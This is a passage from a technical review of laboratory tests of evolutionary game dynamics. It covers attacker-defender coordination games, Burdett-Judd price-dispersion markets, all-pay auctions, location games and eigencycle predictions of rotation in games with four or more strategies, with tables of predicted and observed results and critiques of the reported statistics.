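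Let x and y be the amounts by which the shares of attackers and defenders at target 1 exceed one half. Under the Smith dynamic, players switch to a better action at a rate equal to the difference in payoffs. Near equilibrium this gives

dx/dt = Cx − My, dy/dt = Mx + Cy.

The eigenvalues are C ± Mi, so C determines how fast deviations grow and M determines how fast they rotate. Over one full rotation, a small deviation grows by a factor of e^(2πC/M).

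Two criteria that theorists use to classify equilibria do not reflect this difference in degree. The first is whether a small group of deviators can earn more than the players who stay at equilibrium. The second, positive definiteness, is whether any small departure creates incentives to move further away. With C = 0, deviators never earn more, and the equilibrium is neutrally stable. If C is positive, even by one cent, the equilibrium is unstable by both criteria. When attackers and defenders crowd into the same target, the defenders' gains from the conflict cancel the attackers' losses, leaving only the gain from coordination.

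The adjustment rules make different predictions when C is positive but small. The best response and Smith dynamics predict a lasting cycle. The logit dynamics predict one only if precision exceeds 2/C, with payoffs measured in dollars per minute. This threshold is 10 at C = $0.20 and 0.83 at C = $2.40.

### What attackers and defenders did

Stephenson ran two sessions of 20 players for each of three treatments. Each session had eight 40-second periods. Players moved a bar to choose any mixture of the two targets, and a line on the screen showed what each mixture would currently earn. They could not see other players' choices directly.

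In the table, distance is the straight-line distance between the population state and an even split. The logit predictions use Stephenson's estimate of the noise in players' choices, which corresponds to a precision of about 1.7.

| | Zero coordination | Weak coordination | Strong coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and C, dollars a minute | 5.00 and 0 | 4.80 and 0.20 | 2.60 and 2.40 |
| Growth of a small deviation per lap, Smith | None | 1.3 times | 330 times |
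| Greatest distance on the best response cycle | No cycle | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Average distance predicted by logit | 0 | 0 | 0.411 |
| Average distance observed | 0.067 | 0.071 | 0.226 |
| Cycle rotation index | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Play stayed more than three times as far from equilibrium under strong coordination as in the weak or zero treatment. Nash equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium and the TASP all predict an even split in every treatment, so none of them explains the difference. The stability criteria group the weak treatment with the strong one, but players in the weak treatment behaved almost exactly like those in the zero treatment.

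Averages alone would not have shown this result. Stephenson (2017) reported in his dissertation, *Adaptive Behavior in Continuous Time*, that average shares were within one percentage point of one half under both zero and strong coordination. The rotation index alone would also have shown little, since it was high in all three treatments. Comparing games with the same equilibrium but different strengths of instability made it possible to test a prediction about distance.

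The p-values below 0.001 overstate the statistical evidence, because Stephenson treated each period as an observation even though the same 20 people played all eight periods of a session. Each treatment also had only two sessions. Still, the difference is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

The weak treatment also does little to distinguish between the three adjustment rules. The best response cycle reaches a distance of only 0.04, and the Smith cycle is about the same size. Both are smaller than the average distance of 0.067 under zero coordination, where no rule predicts a lasting cycle. A cycle this small could easily have occurred without raising the average distance much.

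The rules are easier to tell apart when coordination is strong. The best response cycle passes close to the corners of the state space, where nearly all attackers and nearly all defenders choose the same target, and its average distance is almost 0.6. The logit prediction was closer to the observed distance but still almost twice as large.

### Where sign-preservation failed

The predictions for Hawk-Dove rest on sign-preservation, the assumption that behaviour moves toward the action with the higher payoff. Oprea and colleagues use the term to mean that an action's share rises when it has a higher payoff than the alternative, but Stephenson uses it to mean that individuals switch only from worse actions to better ones.

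Stephenson's condition is stricter. If three players switch to the better action and one switches to the worse, the better action's share rises, but the player who switched to the worse action violates Stephenson's condition. The logit dynamics can violate both conditions. For example, if 90% of a group already use an action that pays slightly more, but revising players choose it only 60% of the time, its share falls.

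Stephenson's players often switched to the action that was earning less, even though the screen showed them the payoffs. Arigapudi and colleagues put the proportion of players who did this at 10% to 20%. Switches to the better action were more common, as the logit dynamics predict. Some switches to the worse action may have been late reactions. If a player decided to switch to target 1 while it paid more, but acted just after it lost its advantage, the move was counted as a switch to the worse action.

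These switches contradict the condition on individuals but not necessarily the condition on shares. Stephenson also argued in his dissertation that sign-preserving cycles should approach the boundary of the state space under strong coordination, but the observed cycles stayed in the interior. This is evidence against the best response and Smith rules, but weaker evidence against sign-preservation of shares, because the size of a cycle also depends on how quickly each group responds.

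Theorists often assume sign-preservation because it helps ensure that a population can rest only at a Nash equilibrium. Stephenson inferred from the violations that long-run play may often settle away from Nash equilibrium. His own games could not test this, because symmetrical errors leave an even split unchanged. Hawk-Dove can test it because errors should lower the share of hawks, but the two experiments with the same matrix have so far given conflicting results on whether this happens.

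## Price competition and all-pay auctions

In nearly all the experiments so far, players had four actions or fewer. Sellers who set prices and bidders in an auction choose from a range of prices or bids, and their earnings depend heavily on rank, such as how many rivals charge more. A mixed equilibrium is then a distribution over that range. Its stability depends on how much a player gains from each step up in rank.

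### Why sellers spread out

Kenneth Burdett and Kenneth Judd published a model in 1983 that explains why shops charge different prices for the same product. Each buyer wants one unit. By chance, some buyers receive one price quotation and others receive two or three. A buyer takes the lowest price she has seen unless it exceeds p*, the price above which it is worth paying a search cost for new quotations. Sellers have no production costs.

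No single price can be an equilibrium. If every seller charged the same price, a seller who charged slightly less would win all the buyers who compared her price with another. If prices fell very low, a seller would do better to charge p* and sell only to buyers who had seen no other price. In equilibrium, prices are spread over a range in which a high price with few sales earns as much as a low price with many.

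Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the shares of buyers who receive one, two and three quotations, and let u be the share of sellers who charge less than a given seller. With 100 buyers for every seller, that seller's sales are

D(u) = 100[q₁ + 2q₂(1 − u) + 3q₃(1 − u)²].

A buyer with two quotations is twice as likely as a buyer with one to have seen this seller's price, and buys from her if the other price is higher, which happens with probability 1 − u.

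*An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2021) tested this model with two sets of parameters chosen to give the same maximum price.

| | Unstable market | Stable market |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers with one, two and three quotations | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Search cost | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Range of equilibrium prices | 0.90 to 1.80 | 1.11 to 1.80 |
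| Median equilibrium price | 1.20 | 1.48 |
| Interquartile range | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Profit per seller | 120 | 144 |

The interquartile range is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of price. In the unstable market, a seller who charges 1.80 sells only to the two thirds of buyers with one quotation and earns 66.7 × 1.80 = 120. A seller must earn the same at every other equilibrium price. The share of sellers charging less than p must therefore be F(p) = 2 − 1.8/p, so the median price is 1.20.

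### The stability test

Ed Hopkins and Robert Seymour worked out in 2002 when sellers who learn by simple rules will reach this equilibrium. Suppose the distribution of prices departs slightly from it, so that the share of sellers below each price p changes by a small amount g(p). Some prices gain sellers and others lose them, and the profit from each price changes too. Multiplying the two changes at each price and adding up the results gives

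−½K ∫ g² (log D)″ dF,

where K is the equilibrium profit and the two primes mean the second derivative with respect to u. If this sum is positive, the prices that gained sellers have on average become more profitable, so the departure tends to grow. If it is negative, the departure tends to shrink.

The equilibrium is therefore stable if the logarithm of D is convex at every rank and unstable if it is concave at every rank. Both results hold for every rule in a large class that includes the replicator dynamics and various forms of imitation and reinforcement learning. If the logarithm is convex at some ranks and concave at others, stability can depend on the rule.

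The sign of the second derivative is the sign of

6q₁q₃ − 4q₂² − 12q₂q₃(1 − u) − 18q₃²(1 − u)².

For the unstable market, this equals −4/9 at every rank. For the stable market, it is 0.44 − 0.12(1 − u) − 0.18(1 − u)², which is positive at every rank, rising from 0.14 for the lowest-priced seller to 0.44 for the highest-priced.

Sales at three ranks show why the two markets differ.

| | Highest price | Middle price | Lowest price |
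|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable market | 66.7 | 100 | 133.3 |
| Stable market | 80 | 97.5 | 130 |

In the unstable market, each step down in price rank brings a seller 33.3 more sales. Sellers with lower prices earn less per sale, so the percentage increase in sales matters more than the number of added customers. Moving from the highest price to the middle raises sales by 50%, while moving from the middle to the lowest raises them by only 33%. A middling result is almost as good as a win, and the same property made Rock-Paper-Scissors game U_a unstable. In the stable market, the two steps raise sales by 22% and 33%, so winning is worth more. Hopkins and Seymour concluded that stability requires "sufficient ignorance", meaning enough buyers who see only one price.

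Errors can stabilise the unstable market, just as they can stabilise the game U_a. Cason and colleagues calculated that the logit dynamics cycle in this market only if precision exceeds about 0.69 in the units of their model. In the stable market, the dynamics settle at every level of precision.

### Undercutting and jumping back

Suppose five sellers in the unstable market all charge the same price p. A sixth seller who charges slightly less earns about 133.3p, while one who charges 1.80, the top of the range, earns 120. Undercutting therefore earns more until p falls to 0.90, when the best reply jumps to 1.80. In the stable market, the jump comes at 1.11.

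If everyone did this at once, prices would fall in steps and then jump back up together. Francis Edgeworth described this pattern of gradual price cuts and sudden increases, now called an Edgeworth cycle, among sellers with limited capacity, and economists have since found similar patterns in several real markets. At most moments of the cycle, all the sellers charge nearly the same price.

Cason and colleagues instead simulated sellers who adjust gradually and make small errors. A range of prices then remains in use throughout, and the cycle involves the spread of prices as well as their level:

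1. Prices start high and widely spread. Sellers undercut one another, so the median falls and prices bunch together.
2. The median levels off at a low price, where further undercutting earns little.
3. A few sellers jump to high prices, which widens the spread.
4. Others follow and the median rises sharply. Undercutting then begins again.

This path runs clockwise on a graph with the median on the horizontal axis and the interquartile range on the vertical. In the simulations, the path continued indefinitely with the unstable parameters and spiralled into the equilibrium with the stable ones.

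### The experiment

Cason and colleagues ran 39 markets at Purdue University between 2017 and 2020. The sellers were undergraduates in 30 of them and business professionals studying part-time for an MBA in the other nine. The professionals averaged 13 years of work experience, and about 42% had set prices in their jobs. Every market had six sellers, except one market of professionals that had five. The computer played the buyers.

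Each student market lasted 32 trading periods and each professional market 16. Periods were 90 seconds long, but most of those with slow price adjustment lasted 150 seconds. Sellers used a slider to choose any price from 0 to 1.80 and could change their price at any time. A price change of a tenth of the range took 0.07 seconds in the fast treatment, 0.72 in the medium treatment and 3.6 in the slow one. Every market used both sets of parameters.

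In 23 markets, including all those with professionals, sellers saw their rivals' current prices and a line showing the profit they would earn at every possible price. In eight other markets, sellers saw their rivals' prices but not the profit line, and in another eight they saw neither. Sellers in these 16 markets first had four practice periods with the full display.

The table gives results for the 23 markets with full information. The cycle rotation index is calculated as in the Rock-Paper-Scissors experiment, with clockwise as the predicted direction.

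| | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median price, stable (equilibrium 1.48) | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Median price, unstable (equilibrium 1.20) | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.32 |
| Rotation index, stable | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Rotation index, unstable | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Amplitude, stable | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.103 |
| Amplitude, unstable | 0.145 | 0.122 | 0.121 |

### Average prices

Nash equilibrium predicted the median price in the stable market almost exactly. It correctly predicted lower prices in the unstable market, but the median there was 12 to 14 cents above the prediction. The spread of prices was less informative because Cason and colleagues had chosen parameters that gave the two markets similar equilibrium spreads, to concentrate on cycles.

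The gap in the unstable market does not clearly support evolutionary theory, because the stability test predicts that prices will not settle but does not predict their average. Errors could also explain some of the gap, even without a cycle. Suppose sellers choose among all prices from 0 to 1.80 with a precision of 0.1 per point of profit, so that they pick the better of two prices 73% of the time when it earns ten points more. The quantal response equilibrium (QRE) then has a median of about 1.28 in the unstable market and 1.46 in the stable one. Errors of this size raise the predicted median by about 8 cents in the unstable market, where the observed median was above the Nash prediction, and barely change it in the stable market.

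A smooth QRE does not explain why sellers chose exactly 1.80 so often. In the stable market they did so about 9% of the time with full information and up to 14% with less. Sellers may have chosen this maximum price because it was convenient, or because they hoped others would choose it too. If all six had charged 1.80, each would have earned 180 points, although one who slightly undercut the others could have earned nearly 240 in the unstable market. The middle half of sellers had average earnings between 135 and 144 points over the whole experiment, so groups did not sustain such cooperation for long.

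### Rotation and the size of the cycles

The rotation index was significantly positive in every treatment, so sellers were not drawing prices independently from a fixed distribution. With fast adjustment and full information, prices went through one net cycle about every 12 seconds.

The stable markets kept cycling when they should have stopped. Their index averaged between 0.54 and 0.58 at the three speeds in the first half of each period, and between 0.49 and 0.63 in the second half. The number of laps did not fall either. Cason and colleagues left open whether the cycles would eventually shrink in much longer periods. Random choices may have kept the cycles going, as in the other small groups.

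Stability affected the size of the cycles more than their direction. Amplitude was 67% larger in the unstable markets than in the stable ones when adjustment was fast, 33% larger when it was medium and 17% larger when it was slow. The differences were similar with limited information, although the difference under slow adjustment was not significant.

Cason and colleagues drew the tripwire straight down from the centre of the cycle, so amplitude is how far the interquartile range has dropped below its average when the median price passes its own average on the way down. With fast adjustment and full information, the interquartile range at that point was roughly 0.27 in the unstable markets and 0.35 in the stable ones, so sellers in the unstable markets bunched more tightly while they undercut one another.

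With the tripwire drawn sideways from the centre, amplitude measured how far the median price fell below its average. By this measure, however, swings were only 10% to 15% larger in the unstable markets than in the stable ones, and the difference was clearly significant only with fast adjustment. The range of equilibrium prices is also 30% wider in the unstable market, so somewhat larger swings could be expected even if stability had no effect. The evidence that instability produces tighter bunching is stronger than the evidence that it produces larger price swings.

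Cason and colleagues acknowledge that reducing six prices to their median and interquartile range can make some movements that do not repeat look like cycles and can hide some true cycles. They obtained similar results when they used the mean and standard deviation instead.

### What sellers needed to see

Subjects in the Rock-Paper-Scissors experiment had a heat map of every action's payoff, so it was unclear whether people would cycle regularly without such a display. In the price markets, they did. When the screen showed rivals' prices but not the profit line, the index was between 0.50 and 0.60 in all treatments. When it showed neither, the index fell to between 0.27 and 0.34 with fast or medium adjustment. With slow adjustment and neither display, it was 0.47 in the stable markets and 0.71 in the unstable ones.

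Sellers in the markets with no price information could see only their own profit, so they could not have calculated a best reply to current prices. They may have learned from the practice periods, or by trying different prices, that cutting prices pays until profits become too low.

Professionals charged about the same prices as students. Their prices rotated less consistently, and with fast adjustment their index was slightly lower in the unstable markets (0.47) than in the stable ones (0.51). Experience in setting prices therefore did not make prices settle.

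Individual sellers showed only a moderate tendency to move their prices in the direction of the best reply. When the best reply was above a seller's current price, 61% of changes were upward, and when it was below, 58% were downward. Sellers also left their price unchanged more often when they should have cut it (53% of the time) than when they should have raised it (43%).

The shape of the profit line helps to explain this difference. Suppose a seller in the unstable market charges 1.50, two rivals charge more, and the closest lower price is 1.40. She earns 140. Cutting her price to 1.45 wins no new customers and reduces her profit to 135, but cutting it to just below 1.40 raises her profit to 149. A seller who experiments with small changes will find that increases usually raise her profit at first and cuts usually do not. This may have helped to keep prices high in the unstable market,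 although sellers in the stable market faced the same difficulty.

### The missing opening seconds

Cason and colleagues dropped the first 10 or 15 seconds of every period from their analysis, because sellers were still moving away from randomly assigned starting prices. Their analysis therefore covers a cycle already under way and does not test where prices first move from a known starting point.

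The design would have allowed a good test. In most markets, the starting prices ranged from 1.10 to 1.60 in steps of 0.10, so each period began with nearly the same distribution. A seller who starts at 1.60 in the unstable market can earn about 147 by undercutting everyone but only 120 by charging 1.80. In the stable market, the same choices earn about 143 and 144. The sellers with the highest prices should therefore cut them quickly in the unstable market and show no strong preference in the stable one. With fast adjustment, most of a lap could fit within the dropped seconds.

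### Earlier markets in rounds

Cason and Friedman (2003) tested the Burdett-Judd model with sellers who set prices simultaneously in each round. Apart from benchmark cases, they used only parameters for which the equilibrium is unstable. In *Eigenmanifold in Game*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 910 rounds of these data and noted that prices often converged to the maximum when every buyer saw only one price and to zero when every buyer saw more than one. When some buyers saw one price and others saw more, prices remained dispersed.

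Cason, Friedman and Florian Wagener returned to the same experiment in 2005 to look for cycles. They found that small price changes were more likely to be downward than upward, as Edgeworth's account predicts. But a typical run lasted only 30 rounds, enough for one or two complete cycles. They also had no data from a stable market with dispersed prices, so they could not tell whether stability made a difference.

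The 2021 experiment improved on both points by producing hundreds of cycles per session and comparing stable with unstable markets. It also removed simultaneous price setting, so the cycles that persisted in the stable markets cannot come from the large, synchronised steps that may explain cycling in games played in rounds.

### All-pay auctions

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays their bid whether or not they win. Economists use it to model contests such as lobbying, in which the losers cannot recover what they have spent. It resembles price competition, except that bidders try to outbid one another by small amounts, whereas sellers undercut one another. Once winning costs as much as the prize is worth, it becomes better to bid nothing. Low bids are then enough to win, and bidding rises again.

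Stephenson and Brown (2021), in *Playing the field in all-pay auctions*, compared two bidders competing for one prize with three bidders competing for two. Suppose each prize is worth v, no bidder can win more than one, and F(b) is the share of bids below b. In a symmetric equilibrium, every bid from 0 to v earns zero on average:

- With two bidders and one prize, vF(b) − b = 0, so F(b) = b/v.
- With three bidders and two prizes, a bidder loses only if both rivals bid more. This gives v[1 − (1 − F(b))²] − b = 0, so F(b) = 1 − √(1 − b/v).

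Bids are therefore spread evenly in the one-prize auction, with an average of v/2. In the two-prize auction they are concentrated near the top, with an average of 2v/3 and a median of 3v/4.

The reasoning behind Hopkins and Seymour's test also applies here. Bids do not affect the value of a prize, so the relevant curvature is that of the probability of winning, not of its logarithm. The table gives this probability for bidders at three ranks.

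| | Lowest bid | Middle bid | Highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bidders, one prize | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Three bidders, two prizes | 0% | 75% | 100% |

In the two-prize auction, a middling bid is nearly as good as the highest, so the equilibrium is unstable. In the one-prize auction, the steps from lowest to middling and from middling to highest are equal, so the equilibrium is on the borderline between stable and unstable. Adding the rival's bid to each bidder's payoff and subtracting half the prize would make the one-prize auction a zero-sum game without changing anyone's incentives. As in ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, the best response and logit dynamics should converge, while the replicator dynamics should keep circling.

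Stephenson and Brown let bidders change their bids at any time and showed them the resulting payoffs almost immediately. They tested evolutionary theory's prediction that bids would converge with one prize and cycle with two. Bids cycled in both auctions but were less stable with two prizes. As in the price markets, the theory ranked the treatments correctly by stability but wrongly predicted that one of them would settle.

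Because the one-prize auction is on the borderline of stability, its cycles are less surprising than those in the stable price market. They contradict exact best response dynamics in a large population, but they could come from replicator-like imitation or from random choices in a small group. The comparison also changed both the number of bidders and the number of prizes. An auction with three bidders and one prize would help to separate their effects. A middle-ranked bidder in that auction wins only 25% of the time, so the same test predicts a stable equilibrium.

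Average bids were below the Nash equilibrium, whereas most earlier experiments, run in rounds, had found bids above it. Errors could lower bids in the two-prize auction, because uniformly random bids between 0 and v average v/2 instead of 2v/3. If bids in the one-prize auction are limited to the same range, errors could not lower the average there, because the Nash equilibrium is already uniform and gives every bid the same expected payoff, which makes it the QRE at every precision. Underbidding in that auction would need another explanation, such as bidders bidding low to let one another earn more.

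### A location game that reverses direction

Sellers who cut prices slowly and raise them suddenly could be following a familiar commercial habit, so a better test would use a game where the predicted pattern is the reverse. *Cyclical behavior in large location games*, published by Charness, Friedman and colleagues in May 2026, reports such an experiment. Players chose positions along a line in continuous time, and the researchers compared four values of a parameter γ (2, 3.6, 4.4 and 6).

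Wang and colleagues divided the line into eight intervals and measured the net movement between every pair. At γ = 2, players mostly moved down in small steps and occasionally made large jumps up, like sellers in an Edgeworth cycle. At γ = 6, they mostly moved up in small steps and occasionally jumped from the top to the middle. Activity also shifted from the lower part of the line at γ = 2 to the upper part at γ = 6.

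The replicator dynamics predict both the reversal and the shift without any parameters fitted to the players' choices. Nash equilibrium predicts how often players use each part of the line, and this prediction also changes with γ, but it does not predict small steps one way and large jumps back.

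## Predicting rotation in games with four or more strategies

With three strategies, one number describes how a population rotates. The strategies' shares add up to one, so Rock and Paper must rotate around each other at the same rate as Paper and Scissors, and as Scissors and Rock. Four strategies make six pairs, and three of the rotations can vary independently. The population can then turn clockwise in one pair, counter-clockwise in another and not at all in a third.

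Researchers at Zhejiang University developed a method that predicts the rotation of every pair. It uses the same linear approximation near the equilibrium as the calculation for games S and U_a, but uses its eigenvectors instead of its eigenvalues.

### The calculation for a four-strategy game

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Theory and Experiment of Dynamic Structure in Four-strategy Game*, used a game designed by Hofbauer and Sigmund. The table gives the row player's points.

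| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each strategy earns points only against the one before it, and strategy 1 earns points against strategy 4. The only equilibrium that mixes all four has shares in the ratio a : a : a : 1, so at a = 1 each share is one quarter.

Take a = 1 and let y₁ to y₄ be the deviations from one quarter. Strategy 2's payoff is the share of strategy 1, so it rises by y₁, and the average payoff does not change for small deviations. The replicator dynamics become

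dy₁/dt = ¼y₄, dy₂/dt = ¼y₁, dy₃/dt = ¼y₂, dy₄/dt = ¼y₃.

An eigenvector is a pattern of deviations that keeps its shape over time. It may grow, shrink or rotate, but the strategies keep the same relative sizes and timing. One eigenvector here is (1, −i, −1, i), with the eigenvalue i/4. The size of each component is how far that share swings, and its angle as a complex number is when the share peaks. In ordinary functions, the pattern is any small multiple of

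y₁ = cos(t/4), y₂ = sin(t/4), y₃ = −cos(t/4), y₄ = −sin(t/4).

Each strategy peaks a quarter of a cycle after the one before it. On a graph of strategy 1 (horizontal) against strategy 2 (vertical), the population moves counter-clockwise around a circle. On a graph of strategy 1 against strategy 3, it moves back and forth along a line, because strategy 1 falls exactly when strategy 3 rises.

The predicted rotation of a pair is the product of the two sizes and the sine of the angle between them. This gives 1 for the pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, −1 for 1–4, and 0 for 1–3 and 2–4. The researchers call these numbers eigencycles, and in later work they call the whole list an eigenmanifold.

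The measured counterpart is angular momentum, which Wang also used for the experiment with the Dumb strategy. For strategies m and n, it is the average over all rounds of

yₘ(t)yₙ(t+1) − yₙ(t)yₘ(t+1).

If y₁ falls from 0.1 to 0 while y₂ rises from 0 to 0.1, that round contributes 0.01.

### Four strategies in the laboratory

For other values of a, the six predictions are (1 + a)/2, (1 − a)/2, −1, (1 + a)/2, 0 and 1. The predicted direction of rotation for strategies 1 and 3 therefore reverses when a goes from below 1 to above 1. Wang and colleagues ran eight groups of six students at a = ¼ and eight at a = 4, with random pairwise matching for 1,000 rounds. The table gives each rotation relative to that of strategies 3 and 4.

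| Pair | a = ¼, predicted | a = ¼, measured | a = 4, predicted | a = 4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 1.32 |
| 1–3 | 0.38 | 0.33 | −1.50 | −0.45 |
| 1–4 | −1.00 | −1.06 | −1.00 | −0.89 |
| 2–3 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 2.50 | 1.43 |
| 2–4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 3–4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Strategies 1 and 3 reversed direction as predicted, which is the experiment's best evidence for the predictions. The correlations between predicted and measured rotation were 0.997 at a = ¼ and 0.953 at a = 4, but these are weaker evidence than they appear, because even the predictions for the wrong value of a give correlations of 0.64 and 0.81. At a = 4, the measured rotations were also much more equal to one another than predicted, and resemble those the formula gives for a just below 2.

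Average play in this experiment differed from the Nash equilibrium, which Wang and colleagues called a puzzle. The method predicted the directions of rotation correctly even though it assumes small movements around the equilibrium, and play was not centred there.

### O'Neill's card game

Wang and Yao (2021), in *Human Social Cycling Spectrum*, applied the method to six data sets from O'Neill's game: O'Neill's own, one from Binmore and colleagues, and four from Okano. The game has two players with four cards each, which makes eight shares and 28 pairs of shares. Player A wins when both show Jokers, so, as in matching pennies, A should play the Joker more when B plays it more, and B should play it less when A plays it more. The replicator dynamics predict that rotation is fastest between the two Joker shares.

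The Jokers rotated in the predicted direction in all six data sets. In O'Neill's data, this amounted to about two net laps for each pair of players over 105 rounds. When Wang and Yao regressed the 28 measured rotations on the predicted ones, the predictions explained between 72% and 86% of the variation.

Wang and Yao also reported discovering a "fine structure". The theory predicts rotation strengths in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1 for two Jokers, for a Joker and an opponent's number card, and for two players' number cards. The averages in the data matched this ratio, but any data would, even from random play, because each player's shares add up to one. If the Jokers' rotation is L, the rotations of A's Joker with B's three number cards must add up to −L, so they average −L/3. By the same argument, the nine pairs of number cards average L/9.

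The regressions are still informative, because random play at equilibrium would typically have given an R² of only about 0.1. But they mostly show that the Jokers rotated, which a single measurement could have shown.

The number cards provide a more independent test. Player B wins when the number cards match, so cards with the same number should rotate in the opposite direction from the Jokers. The slower patterns that contain this prediction explained at most 7% of the variation in any data set. In four of the six data sets, same-numbered cards rotated more in the predicted direction than different-numbered cards did. They rotated about equally in one and less in the other.

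### Strategies that rise before they disappear

Evolutionary theory predicts temporary movements as well as rotation that can continue indefinitely. A strategy is dominated if another earns at least as much whatever the opponent does, and more in some cases. Players can eliminate dominated strategies one after another, because a strategy may become dominated only after the opponent drops some of their own. Until then, that strategy may be the most profitable choice.

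Wang and Wang (2023, *Pulse in collapse*) looked for such rises, which they call pulses, in three versions of a simplified poker game. Each player draws one of three cards and has two moves for each card, so each player has eight strategies. In version A, repeated elimination leaves only X2 and X6 for the first player and Y2 and Y4 for the second. The table gives the first player's payoffs, multiplied by six.

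| | Average against all eight strategies | Against Y2 | Against Y4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X4 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| X6 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| X8 | 3 | 0 | −2 |

X8 earns the most against an opponent who chooses at random, so it should become common first. Once the opponent has learned to play Y2 and Y4, X8 never earns more than X2 and often earns less, so it should disappear. Wang and Wang's simulations with a logit rule predicted that X8 would be more common than X2 and X6 early on, that X4 would be more common than X6 slightly later, and that X2 and X6 would eventually replace X4 and X8.

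In each version of the experiment, 12 fixed pairs played 1,000 rounds. Players did not see the payoff table and learned only their own payoff and the opponent's strategy after each round. By the last 200 rounds of version A, the first players were choosing X2 or X6 90% of the time.

One test compares the running totals of choices. A strategy that rises early builds up a lead, so X6 takes longer to overtake it.

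| X6's total finally overtakes that of | Predicted round | Observed round |
|---|---|---|
| X5 | 65 | 139 |
| X7 | 116 | 92 |
| X1 | 117 | 106 |
| X4 | 177 | 169 |
| X8 | 209 | 186 |

Apart from X5, the order is correct and the timing is close. Wang and Wang chose the model's precision and step size to bring its long-run play close to equilibrium, without fitting them to the players' choices.

Wang and Wang also divided the session into blocks of ten rounds and found nine cases in which a dominated strategy was significantly more common than a surviving one. Six were in version A, three in version C and none in version B. Five of the nine were among the 18 strongest pulses that the logit model predicted. They calculated that the probability of so many matching by chance was 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

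That calculation assumes that a pulse is as likely in round 900 as in round 20, so any theory that predicts early pulses would do well. If we count only the first 100 rounds, which include every predicted and observed pulse, the probability rises to about two in a million. This is still too low because the pulses are not independent. For example, X8's leads over X2 and X6 in rounds 11 to 20 both come from the same choices of X8.

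Wang and Wang's test by session is no better. In 11 of 12 sessions of version A, the more common of X4 and X8 was used more than the less common of X2 and X6 during the first 40 rounds, but this would happen in about 10 of 12 sessions if all four strategies were equally likely.

A simpler test is to count each player's choices. In the first 40 rounds, X8 was the most common strategy, with 83 of 480 choices compared with the 60 expected from random play, but five players made 63 of those choices. Seven players chose X8 more often than X6, four chose it less often and one chose both equally often. The experiment therefore gives some evidence of a pulse in total play, but not evidence that most players went through one.

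Classical reasoning also helps identify which strategies might rise. Eight of the nine pulses involved strategies that survive the first round of elimination but not later ones. Unlike elimination, the dynamics predict when these strategies will rise or fall.

### Price and location data

*Eigenmanifold in Game* extends the method to choices along a continuous range. Wang and colleagues used data from six treatments: two price markets, one stable and one unstable, in which sellers chose in rounds, and the location game at four values of γ. They divided each range into between 10 and 100 bins, treated each bin as a strategy, and regressed the measured rotations on all the predicted patterns. All 60 regressions were significant at the 1% level. The table gives results for three of the location treatments.

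| γ | Variation explained, 10 bins | p-value, 10 bins | Variation explained, 100 bins | p-value, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 0.001 | 30% | 10⁻²⁸⁶ |
| 4.4 | 61% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 6% | 10⁻²⁹ |
| 6 | 83% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 50% | Reported as 0 |

With finer bins, the predictions explained less of the variation, but the p-values became far smaller because the regression counts each pair of bins as an observation. Ten bins make 45 pairs and 100 bins make 4,950, although the players made no additional choices. At γ = 4.4 with 100 bins, the fastest predicted pattern alone explained less than 1% of the variation but had a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

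These p-values are not valid, because the errors for different pairs are not independent. A single player who moves from one bin to another changes the measured rotation of both bins with every other occupied bin. The same objection applies to the regressions on O'Neill's game. The 60 regressions also reuse six sets of data, so they are not 60 separate tests.

A fairer test would treat each group of players as one observation. Playing a group's record backwards reverses all its rotations, so researchers could reverse the records of randomly chosen groups many times and check how often the fit is as good as in the real data. With eight groups, the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 0.008.

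Some results do not depend on the p-values. The fastest pattern had the predicted direction in all six treatments. With 50 or more bins, it was also stronger than the second fastest, which was stronger than the third. Wang and colleagues derived this order from a simplified model in which the three strengths have the ratio 1 : ½ : ⅓. With 100 bins, the second pattern was 0.37 to 0.67 times as strong as the first, and the third was 0.10 to 0.44 times as strong as the first.

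### Whether the method separates adjustment rules

Wang and colleagues tested only the replicator dynamics, because earlier studies had found no significant difference between the patterns that different rules predict. The patterns are similar because, near equilibrium, the adjusted replicator dynamics and the logit dynamics (when errors are rare) have the same eigenvectors as the standard replicator dynamics, though different eigenvalues.

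Frequent errors in players' choices can be hard to detect. In the four-strategy game at a = 4, the predictions of a logit rule with almost random choices had a correlation of 0.954 with the data, compared with 0.953 for the replicator dynamics. At a = ¼, the replicator dynamics did better, with a correlation of 0.997 compared with 0.953 for the logit rule. The poker experiment did not distinguish between the rules, since the replicator dynamics also predicted five of the nine pulses.

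The eigenvectors can fit well in both stable and unstable games because, unlike the eigenvalues, they do not show whether a cycle will grow or fade.

The relative strength of several patterns may be more informative. Wang, Yao and Wang (2022), in *Eigen mode selection in human subject game experiment*, designed a game with five strategies arranged in a circle. Each strategy earns *a* against the next one in the circle, 1 against the one after that, −1 against the third and −*a* against the fourth. For every value of *a* in the experiment, players in equilibrium choose each strategy with probability one fifth.

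The game has two rotating patterns, one in which each strategy peaks one fifth of a lap away from its neighbour and another in which the distance is two fifths. Changing the parameter *a* alters the speed of each pattern but not its shape. The researchers compared the data with these speeds and with a rough estimate of how players would rotate if they responded only to immediate payoffs. In each table cell, the first number is for the one-fifth pattern and the second is for the two-fifths pattern.

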